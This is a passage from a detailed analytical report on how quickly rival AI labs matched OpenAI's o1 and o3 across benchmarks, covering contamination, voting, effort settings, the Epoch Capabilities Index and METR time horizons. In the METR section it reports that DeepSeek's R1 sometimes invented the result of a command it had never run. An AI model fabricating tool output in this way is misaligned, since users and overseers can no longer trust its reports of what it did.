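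The project's overall averages, 65.0% for o1 and 64.2% for R1, are also misleadingly close, because R1's includes a third competition that o1 never took and on which R1 scored 80.8%. On the two exams that both models took, R1 averaged 55.8%.

To check whether exam questions had leaked into training data, the researchers compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and probably less common in training data. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba, beat its predicted AIME 2024 score by about 40 points, so its result on that exam is poor evidence that an open-weight model had caught up by November 2024.

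Even a new exam can contain problems similar to ones already online, as the researchers found for eight AIME 2025 questions. The first question, for instance, asks in which number bases 17 divides 97, and someone had already posted the same problem on Quora in algebraic form. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers concluded that these overlaps did not affect the overall results. Keeping a benchmark's questions private reduces the risk, but outsiders then cannot check the scores.

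### Coding scores

Coding tests leave more decisions to the tester than mathematics exams do. For a Codeforces rating, the tester chooses which past contests to simulate, how many submissions to allow and how to convert the results into a rating. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's ratings for o1-preview differ by 170 points, a lead that should win 73% of the time under the Elo formula. A gap that large between two companies' models could therefore come entirely from differences in how they were tested.

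OpenAI's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how much submission limits can matter. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, selected 50 of them using test cases and a scoring function, and earned 213 points. Choosing the submissions at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

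LiveCodeBench scores depend on the dates of the problems. DeepSeek tested R1 on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, whereas xAI used problems from 1 October 2024 to 1 February 2025. Either set could be harder, and an earlier start date makes it more likely that a model saw some of the solutions in training. xAI's headline score of 79.4% also appears to rely on a vote among several answers to each problem. If both companies tested a third model under the same rules, the difference between its two scores roughly shows how much the difficulty differed.

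A SWE-bench Verified score depends on both the model and its agent set-up, the software that lets the model search through files, edit code and run tests. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 39% with an open-source set-up called Agentless, 48.9% in the main chart and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1 on this test by 0.3 points (49.2% to 48.9%), far less than the 22 points that a change of set-up can add.

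OpenAI also used only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own systems. o3-mini's score of 48.9% would have fallen to 46.7% if it had failed all of the other 23, or risen to 51.3% if it had solved them all. Either change is several times larger than R1's lead.

Tools can distort mathematics scores too. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 when it could run Python code, and warns against comparing this with scores from models without tools. Testers should also give every model the same input. Epoch AI uses the same prompt for all models on its *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a set of 45 practice problems. Three of the problems include a picture, which Epoch AI replaces with the code that draws it so that models unable to read images are not at a disadvantage.

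### Thinking effort and cost

A single attempt can be short or very long. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 48.3% for o3-mini at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high. That 38-point range is more than twice Grok 3's gain from voting. During the Grok 3 dispute, a DeepSeek supporter who writes as Teortaxes made this point in a post reproduced by LatestLY. He or she thought that the computing behind o3-mini's high-effort pass@1 score "deserves more scrutiny".

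Matching the reasoning effort of two companies' models is difficult. Higher effort settings make o3-mini use more reasoning tokens, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, another DeepLearning.AI article. R1 had no effort setting when it came out. OpenAI's September scores for o1 came from the maximum setting, while o1's AIME 2025 score came from the medium one, so AIME 2025 may understate o1's lead over R1.

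Cost per answer is easier to compare. In the MathArena tests, one run through a competition cost an average of $24.06 for o1, $1.92 for o3-mini at high effort and $0.72 for R1. With 30 questions in each competition, that is about 80 cents per question for o1 and a little over two cents for R1, so one o1 answer cost about as much as 33 R1 answers.

This is a reason to allow unequal numbers of attempts. A buyer who cares about results per dollar could fairly compare R1's vote over 33 answers with a single answer from o1, and the measured lag might then be shorter. Someone who wants to know which company had the more capable model should hold the number of attempts equal and report the cost separately. Prices are only a rough guide to the computing used, since they also include each company's profit margin.

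### A checklist for comparing two scores

1. Identify the exact version of each model and its effort setting.
2. Use the same number of attempts per question, and give a vote to both models or to neither.
3. Work out the standard error of the gap, and call a smaller gap a tie.
4. Prefer questions that appeared after both models came out, and average only over tests that both models took.
5. For coding, take both scores from one tester who used the same problems, submission limit and agent set-up.
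6. Check that both models had the same tools, and give the cost per answer alongside the scores.

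## The lag on AIME, GPQA and coding, test by test

Rivals caught up with o1 at different times on different tests. On the AIME mathematics exam, a rival passed o1-preview after ten weeks and the full o1's September score after 130 days. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it took 130 days for a rival to pass o1-preview and 158 days to pass the full o1's September score. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software tasks, an Anthropic model was ahead of o1 before o1 came out.

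### The published scores

The tables below give each company's own scores for its models, except where they list another tester. OpenAI published the September scores for o1-preview and o1 together. The label o1-1217 refers to the version of o1 that OpenAI gave developers on 17 December.

| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% | One attempt |
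| o1 (September scores) | 12 September 2024 | 74.4% | 77.3% | One attempt, maximum effort |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | 58.5% | One attempt |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 50.0% | 65.2% | One attempt |
| o1-1217 | 17 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% | One attempt |
| o3 (announced) | 20 December 2024 | 96.7% | 87.7% | Not stated |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% | Average of 64 single attempts |
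| Kimi k1.5 | By 21 January 2025 | 77.5% | – | One attempt |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (update) | 21 January 2025 | 73.3% | 74.2% | One attempt |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 83.9% | 80.2% | One attempt (84.6% on GPQA with a vote) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 61.3% | 78.2% | One attempt, extended thinking |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 92.0% | 84.0% | One attempt |
| o3 (released) | 16 April 2025 | 91.6% | 83.3% | One attempt, high effort |

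Google launched the first version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December without comparable scores, so we cannot use that launch to date the end of OpenAI's lead on any of these tests.

| Model | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 53.6% | 41.3% | LiveCodeBench score from DeepSeek |
| o1 (September scores) | 1,673 | – | – | Ten submissions per problem |
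| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 717 | 38.9% | 50.8% | All scores from DeepSeek |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 1,450 | 51.6% | – | DeepSeek rated o1-preview at 1,428 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | – | 50.0% | – | One attempt |
| o1-1217 | 2,061 | 63.4% | 48.9% | First two scores as listed by DeepSeek |
| o3 (announced) | 2,727 | – | 71.7% | Not stated |
| R1 | 2,029 | 65.9% | 49.2% | SWE-bench with the Agentless set-up |
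| Kimi k1.5 | – | 62.5% | – | One attempt |
| Grok 3 | – | 70.6% | – | One attempt (79.4% with a vote) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 62.3% | 70.3% with a custom set-up |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 70.4% | 63.8% | Custom set-up on SWE-bench |
| o3 (released) | 2,706 | – | 69.1% | High effort |

In this section, a rival has caught up when its score equals or exceeds the target. Near misses are noted separately because several fall short by less than one question is worth.

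### AIME 2024

DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which gives a lag of 69 days. OpenAI listed o1-preview at 42.0% in December, 2.6 points below its September score, but the lag is the same with either figure because R1-Lite-Preview beat both.

No rival matched the full o1's 74.4% until 20 January, when DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%. That was 130 days after OpenAI published the score and 46 days after it released o1 in ChatGPT. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% at almost the same time, and Google's update of 21 January came within 1.1 points of o1, or a third of a question. Because three companies reached about the same level within days of each other, an error in any one company's figures would hardly change the lag.

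R1 also edged past the December version of o1, by 0.6 points, 34 days after developers got it.

### GPQA Diamond

When R1-Lite-Preview passed o1-preview on AIME, it was still 15 points behind on GPQA Diamond, or about 29 of the 198 questions. Two months later, R1 was still 1.8 points behind o1-preview on that test.

R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, was the first model to match o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek released it on the same day as R1. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 75.8% for R1-Zero, above o1-preview and a tenth of a point above o1-1217. (The first version reported 73.3%, exactly o1-preview's score.) The later training that made R1 easier to read and more useful for general tasks seems to have lowered its score on this test by about four points. Google's updated Flash Thinking passed o1-preview a day after R1-Zero, so the lag is 130 days if an experimental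 model like R1-Zero counts and 131 if it doesn't.

OpenAI's September score of 77.3% for the full o1 lasted until Grok 3 beat it on 17 February 2025, 158 days after the score was published and 74 days after o1 arrived in ChatGPT. The dispute over voting does not affect this result, because Grok 3 was ahead of o1 both with single attempts and with a vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same score a week later. DeepSeek first passed it on 28 May 2025, when an updated R1 scored 81.0%. DeepSeek is usually credited with matching o1 in four months, but on this test it took eight and a half.

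The difference is probably because GPQA depends more on knowledge. An AIME problem needs little beyond school mathematics, and a model that reasons for long enough can often solve it. Someone who doesn't know how a particular reagent behaves can't work it out by thinking longer. DeepSeek's small models, which it fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1, most of them reasoning examples, illustrate this. The version with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as R1, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, 11 points above o1-preview, but 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, 24 points below o1-preview.

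The choice of o1 version also matters more on GPQA. Between September and December, o1's AIME score rose by almost five points while its GPQA score fell by 1.6 points. R1-Zero had matched the December GPQA score by 20 January, but no rival reached the higher September score until Grok 3.

### The coding tests

On Codeforces, DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview by 22 rating points in DeepSeek's own comparison, enough to win about 53% of the time. The lag is again 69 days. After 130 days, R1's rating of 2,029 passed the 1,673 OpenAI had published for o1.

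The two companies' ratings come from different contests. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) says that OpenAI simulated Division 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek used ten Division 2 contests, which Codeforces designs for lower-rated entrants. No fixed correction converts one scale to the other, because DeepSeek's ratings are 49 points lower than OpenAI's for GPT-4o but 170 points higher for o1-preview. Subtracting 170 points from R1's rating would still leave it well above 1,673, so the match is probably real.

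But a rating also depends on how the tester selects among the model's answers. OpenAI rated its programming-trained version of o1 at 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and OpenAI's full selection method raised it to 2,214. The total gain of 407 points is larger than R1's apparent lead of 356 over o1.

The LiveCodeBench results are similar but less certain. R1-Lite-Preview was two points behind o1-preview in November, and R1 was 2.5 points ahead of o1-1217 in January. A different mix of problems could easily produce either gap. R1 solved all the easy problems, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones, so replacing a tenth of the test, all hard problems, with easy ones would raise its score by more than six points. Alibaba reported a score of 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview, while DeepSeek measured 41.9% for the same model.

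OpenAI's reasoning models had almost no lead on SWE-bench Verified. In DeepSeek's tests, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024 scored 50.8%, above both o1-1217 and R1, although it was not a reasoning model. It came out 40 days after o1-preview, which scored 41.3%, and more than six weeks before the full o1 reached ChatGPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 16.0% on AIME, so which company led in late 2024 depended on whether a buyer wanted help with software or mathematics.

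### Was R1 on a par with o1?

DeepSeek based its claim of parity on a comparison with o1-1217. It ran R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports, because it had trouble accessing OpenAI's API from mainland China. OpenAI's December post contains the AIME, GPQA and SWE-bench figures that DeepSeek used, but no Codeforces or LiveCodeBench scores, so those two must come from another source.

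*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, from DeepLearning.AI, puts R1 ahead on five of 11 benchmarks. The 11 appear to include Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile, so five of ten is a better count. Either count gives a gap of 0.3 points the same weight as a gap of 17. The next table compares each gap with its standard error, assuming one attempt per question and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

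| Test | R1 | o1-1217 | R1's lead (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | +0.6 | 7.4 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% | +0.9 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (assuming 300 problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% | +2.5 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% | −4.2 | 3.1 |
| Aider Polyglot | 53.3% | 61.7% | −8.4 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% | −1.0 | 0.2 |
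| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 47.0% | −16.9 | 0.7 |

None of R1's four leads in the table reaches twice its standard error, so none is statistically significant. The two models were also nearly level on Codeforces, where o1's 32-point rating advantage means it would be expected to beat R1 55% of the time. R1's clearest win was on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with thousands of questions, where it led by two points.

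R1's larger deficits are harder to attribute to chance. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing exercises in several programming languages, o1 was more than eight points ahead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, DeepSeek listed o1 at 47.0% and OpenAI's December post listed it at 42.6%, but even the lower figure is over 12 points above R1's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, the one-point gap is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

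o1's lead over R1 is least certain on GPQA. DeepSeek's table marks the lead as significant at the 1% level, but the standard error above suggests that it could be chance. The two calculations probably measure different things. DeepSeek had only o1's published total, so its test could measure how much R1's score varied over 64 attempts but not how the models compared question by question. DeepSeek's test therefore shows that o1 did better on these 198 questions, but it is weaker evidence that o1 would do better on another 198.

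DeepSeek also tested R1 on newer contests. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025 and o1 solved 80%, while MathArena found a larger gap of 11.7 points. On the 2024 AMC 12, an easier contest that students take to qualify for AIME, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0.

"On par" therefore fairly describes R1 and o1 on contest mathematics and contest programming, although o1 had a small edge on new mathematics problems. The phrase overstates R1's performance on science questions, code editing and factual recall. R1 had caught up on tasks where a program can check the answer, which is also where its reinforcement learning had concentrated.

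### How long rivals took to reach o3's announced scores

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* also reported a Codeforces rating of 2,727 and a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

It is unclear how OpenAI obtained the mathematics and science scores. The chart that Willison recorded during the livestream compares o3 with o1, using o1's voting scores of 83.3% on AIME and 78.0% on GPQA. If OpenAI scored both models the same way, o3's scores also came from a vote. The o3 that OpenAI released in April scored lower on all four tests. Beebom reported 83.3% on GPQA Diamond, and the newsletter The Pulse reported 2,706 on Codeforces and 69.1% on SWE-bench. OpenAI (2025) tested the released model at high effort, so a low effort setting cannot explain the drop.

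**AIME 2024.** o3 scored 96.7%, or 29 of the 30 questions. xAI's Grok 3 mini reached 95.8% in February 2025, 59 days after o3 was announced, by taking a vote across multiple attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92.0% with single attempts, 95 days after the announcement. Both scores are within about a question and a half of o3's. It is hard to tell when another model first matched o3 exactly, because companies soon moved on to AIME 2025.

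**GPQA Diamond.** Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, scored 87.5%, less than half a question below o3. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers, scored above 88% on the same day. That was 201 days, or 6.6 months, after o3's announcement. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to clearly match o3 with single attempts, on 18 November, after 333 days, or 10.9 months. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists it at 91.9%. The better estimate of the lag is 6.6 months, because Grok 4 Heavy is a fair comparison if o3's score came from a vote, and Grok 4 practically tied with o3 if the score came from single attempts.

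Open-weight models took longer. DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that reasons at greater length, on 1 December 2025. It scored 85.7%, two points below the score OpenAI had announced for o3 more than 11 months earlier.

**Codeforces.** DeepSeek's December 2025 comparison rates Gemini 3 Pro at 2,708 and V3.2-Speciale at 2,701. Neither reached 2,727, but Gemini 3 Pro's 19-point deficit means losing about 53% of the time, and the difference between two companies' testing methods can be many times larger. Gemini 3 Pro is also rated two points above the o3 that OpenAI released. A lag of about 333 days, or 11 months, is therefore reasonable.

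This estimate of the lag may be too long. OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months after o3, scored only 2,537 in the same comparison. If GPT-5 was at least as good as o3 at programming contests, o3 would have scored no more than about 2,537 under DeepSeek's rules, which would put Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of it. An earlier rival might have matched o3 without anyone testing the two models in the same contests.

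**SWE-bench Verified.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on 22 May 2025, after 153 days.

Nearly all of these lags shrink when measured from the released o3 instead of the announced one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days before o3 and scored slightly higher than the released o3 on both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already about a point ahead of the released o3, though only with a custom set-up. Codeforces is the exception, where the lag is still 216 days, from o3's release to Gemini 3 Pro's. Most of o3's measured lead on the other three tests comes from the four months between its announcement and its release.

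### The lags side by side

The table counts days from 12 September 2024 for o1-preview and o1, and from 20 December 2024 for o3. The o1 column uses the September scores where OpenAI published them, and uses o1-1217's scores for LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench.

| Test | o1-preview | Full o1 | o3's announced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69 (R1-Lite-Preview) | 130 (R1) | 95 for a near miss (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
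| GPQA Diamond | 130 (R1-Zero) | 158 (Grok 3) | 201 (Grok 4 Heavy) or 333 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Codeforces | 69 (R1-Lite-Preview) | 130 (R1) | 333 for a near miss (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench | 130 (R1) | 130 (R1) | No announced score |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | No lead | 153 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Five cells support "four months": o1-preview on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and the full o1 on AIME, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench. All five end on 20 January 2025, so they are not independent confirmations and mostly reflect DeepSeek's release of a strong model that day. The three cells for the full o1 also depend on counting from September rather than December.

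The full o1's lead on GPQA Diamond was about a month longer than the usual claim. The two 69-day cells support "ten weeks" instead, but only for a rival to match o1-preview, which was much weaker than o1 on both tests. The SWE-bench cells for o1-preview and o1 contradict the usual claim. The exact matches for o3 came five to 11 months after its announcement, so its announced scores on GPQA and SWE-bench stood for longer than R1's four months would have suggested.

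## Checking the result with combined indexes and independent tests

Combined indexes and independent tests partly support a four-month lag behind o1-preview, but they don't support the claim that DeepSeek had matched the full o1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), DeepSeek's R1 was the first rival model to pass o1-preview, 130 days after o1-preview's release, but it scored three points below o1. On tests with mostly private questions, R1 often did worse than its ECI score suggests, and on two of them it scored below o1-preview.

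### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Averaging a model's scores on different tests means little, because a point on a hard test is worth more than a point on an easy one and few models have taken the same set. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A logistic curve links them to the score:

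$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, since a slightly better model then solves many more of them.

o1-preview has an ECI score of 135.8, R1 has 139.7 and o1 has 142.7. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, their predicted scores would be 30%, 49% and 63%. If the difficulty were 120, all three would score between 96% and 99%. The three-point ECI gap between R1 and o1 therefore corresponds to about 15 percentage points on the harder benchmark and less than one on the easier benchmark.

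The researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to estimate 255 unknowns. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. This requires plenty of overlap, so the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

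Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Where the ECI places R1

These are Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, with the dates in its table:

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
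|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 135.2 | 124.3–136.9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
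| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |

R1 was the first model from another company to score above either of OpenAI's September models, which gives a lag of 130 days, the same as the usual claim. But the index has no scores for DeepSeek's November preview or for QwQ-32B-Preview, so it can't be used to check whether either matched OpenAI earlier. Two non-reasoning models also came close. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.5 points below o1-preview after 40 days, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.6 points below after 90. If a score within the margin of error counts as a match, the lag is probably 40 days or less.

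R1's score was a little over halfway from o1-preview's to o1's. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the three points between R1 and o1 represent about two and a half months of progress. Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models implies a similar lag, since it passes R1's score in mid-November 2024, 67 days before R1 came out.

It is less certain that R1 was weaker than o1, and the degree of confidence depends on the edition of the index. In the September data, the top of R1's interval is a tenth of a point below the bottom of o1's. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the central estimates are almost the same as in September, but the intervals are about twice as wide and overlap by more than four points.

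DeepSeek took much longer to pass o1 on this scale. Its updated R1 of May 2025 still scored 0.7 points below o1. The first DeepSeek model to score higher was V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, 286 days after OpenAI offered o1 through its API. Alibaba was the first Chinese or open-weight developer to pass o1, with a version of Qwen3 on 25 July, after 220 days.

This fits the test-by-test results, in which DeepSeek's claim of parity held mainly for contest problems. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests, including some that Epoch AI ran itself, but it may still overstate R1's ability. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks are probably skewed towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively for benchmarks.

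### Weak points of the index

On the ECI, OpenAI led for 194 days, 96 with o1-mini and 98 with o1, if any increase in the central estimate counts as a change of leader. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended the lead by scoring two points more than o1, but the intervals around their scores overlap by about a point. Epoch AI's September table lists a later date for Gemini, which extends o1's lead to 104 days and OpenAI's to 200.

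Refitting can move scores by more than these margins. Ho and colleagues published their 2025 estimates on a different scale, which the two fixed points convert to ECI:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - 1.81}{2.65 - 1.81}$$

Their figures of 2.16 for o1-mini and 2.28 for o1 become 138.3 and 141.2, a gap of 2.9 points. By September 2026 the measured gap had roughly doubled to 6.0 points, although neither model had changed.

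API dates cause a different problem with Grok 3. xAI launched it on 17 February 2025, but Epoch AI's table dates it to 9 April, 51 days later, when developers could use it. Its score of 139.1 is for the API version and is below o1's, so moving the date would not change the leader. But that version may not reason as well as the one xAI tested in February, which beat o1 on GPQA Diamond. If it doesn't, the index may omit a rival that passed o1 five weeks before Gemini did.

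A single score also hides how a model's strengths vary between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. So the ECI can show OpenAI ahead in late 2024 even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead on real software tasks. The benchmark weighting is partly arbitrary too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on every model's score.

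### METR's tests of R1

Most of the ECI's benchmarks are public, and a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, keeps most of its tasks private. Its tasks also differ from exam questions because the model has to run commands on a computer, read the output and correct its mistakes, sometimes on work that takes a skilled person hours.

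Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned such results into a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes half the time. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's horizon, the fitted curve is

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

It has the same form as the ECI formula, with the horizon as the capability and the length of the task as the difficulty. The slope $\beta$ shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR published these estimates in June 2025:

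| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Interval | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 22.1 | 11.4–40.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 13.0–58.4 | 4.6 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 17.8–82.2 | 6.0 |
| R1 | 26.9 | 13.7–50.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.2 | 27.9–89.0 | 15.2 |
| R1 (May 2025 update) | 31.2 | 13.0–63.9 | 3.8 |

R1 is again between o1-preview and o1, and o1's horizon is 46% longer than R1's. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At that rate, the gap between R1 and o1 equals just under four months of progress, or a little over two if the doubling time was four months. But the intervals are so wide that these data alone could not show that R1 was worse than o1, or better than o1-preview.

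The order also depends on the success rate. R1 had caught up with o1-preview at 50%, but at 80% it falls slightly behind, and its May update does worse still. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique based on METR's public data, treats the whole curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% point. The whole curve is the better summary for R1, because the 50% point alone doesn't show that it trails o1-preview at 80%.

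An earlier evaluation, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), was less favorable to R1. On 76 tasks, R1 had a time horizon of about 35 minutes, slightly longer than o1-preview's and only two minutes longer than that of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model DeepSeek had released less than a month before. METR was surprised that all the extra reasoning had made so little difference. R1 sometimes invented the result of a command it had never run, and it was bad at recovering from its own errors.

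METR also gave R1 six open-ended problems in AI research, where the aim is to get the best result within a time limit. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile, while o1 needed one hour to reach roughly the same level. This comparison is inexact because METR allowed repeated runs, kept the best result and divided the time differently for different models. But R1 did no better than GPT-4o on these problems.

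METR concluded from the two sets of tasks together that open-weight models were level with the best models of seven months earlier. The seven-month figure does not measure R1's lag behind o1-preview, because o1-preview was less than six months old when the evaluation came out on 5 March 2025, and R1 had already been available for six weeks.

These tests may have put R1 at a disadvantage to OpenAI's models. R1 couldn't call tools in the usual way, so METR had it write commands as blocks of text. For the June estimates, METR spent about one working day getting the best out of each DeepSeek model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. The software around the models also differed, since METR slightly adapted its standard agent set-up for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In March, less than a week of adjustments had noticeably improved R1's results on practice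 tasks, so a longer effort might have raised its horizon further.

### SimpleBench, WeirdML and FrontierMath

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and people, with trick questions mixed in. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and the score is an average over five runs. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The November 2025 leaderboard lists o1-preview at 41.7%, o1 at 40.1% and R1 at 30.9%.

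R1 scored almost 11 points below o1-preview. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, that gap is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's May 2025 update scored 40.8%, just above o1 and within a point of o1-preview, but o1-preview was eight and a half months old by then.

Other companies were much closer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.4% in October 2024, less than one question below o1-preview, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly passed o1-preview the following February. The SimpleBench results also give reason for caution about the ECI's ranking of the September models. The ECI puts o1-mini slightly ahead of o1-preview, but o1-mini scored 18.1% on SimpleBench, less than half of o1-preview's score.

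WeirdML tests models on writing programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems. The model gets five tries in each run, and its best result counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on 19 of these tasks. R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, but it did not catch up with OpenAI's models. Eleven months after o1-preview, neither DeepSeek's update nor the newer Chinese models had matched o1. The post describes its conclusions as tentative because they rest on very few models.

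FrontierMath is a poor check for this comparison, even though it has 338 very difficult mathematics problems, of which only 12 are public. OpenAI paid for its development and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to some of the problems. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test, with Python available, and 11% in Epoch AI's. This threefold difference for one model is larger than most differences between rival models.

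### Public and private tests

Open-weight models generally do poorly on private tests, as R1 did. The threshold method, applied in 2026 to eight private and nine public benchmarks, puts open-weight models roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The public figure matches Epoch AI's estimate. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

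METR's tasks, SimpleBench, WeirdML and FrontierMath are all among the eight private benchmarks, so the pattern is not separate evidence about R1. But it may explain why R1 looked so close to o1 on public benchmarks. Leaked questions, or repeated tuning towards well-known tests, would raise scores on AIME 2024 but have little effect on a test the developer has never seen. R1's weaker showing against o1 on the new AIME exam also fits this explanation.

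A reasonable objection to this explanation is that faulty hosting may have lowered the scores of open-weight models mainly on private tests, where the gap is larger. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company, so they often rent an open-weight model from an outside host that promises not to keep the data. A software fault or poor configuration at the host can make the model perform worse, and this is hard to spot. METR used outside hosts for R1, and in its March evaluation it discarded about 3% of runs because the service was unstable.

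Leaks can also favor the closed models. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems could have raised its scores, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company that made it. Either kind of leak could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

Still, bad hosting can't fully explain R1's shortfall, because R1 also trailed o1 on several tests in DeepSeek's own comparison, for which DeepSeek ran R1 itself. Nobody has published a figure for how much hosting lowered R1's scores on the private tests. Because the weights are public, a tester could measure this effect by running the same public benchmark on several hosts and on a carefully checked private copy of the model.

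### Which four-month claim survives

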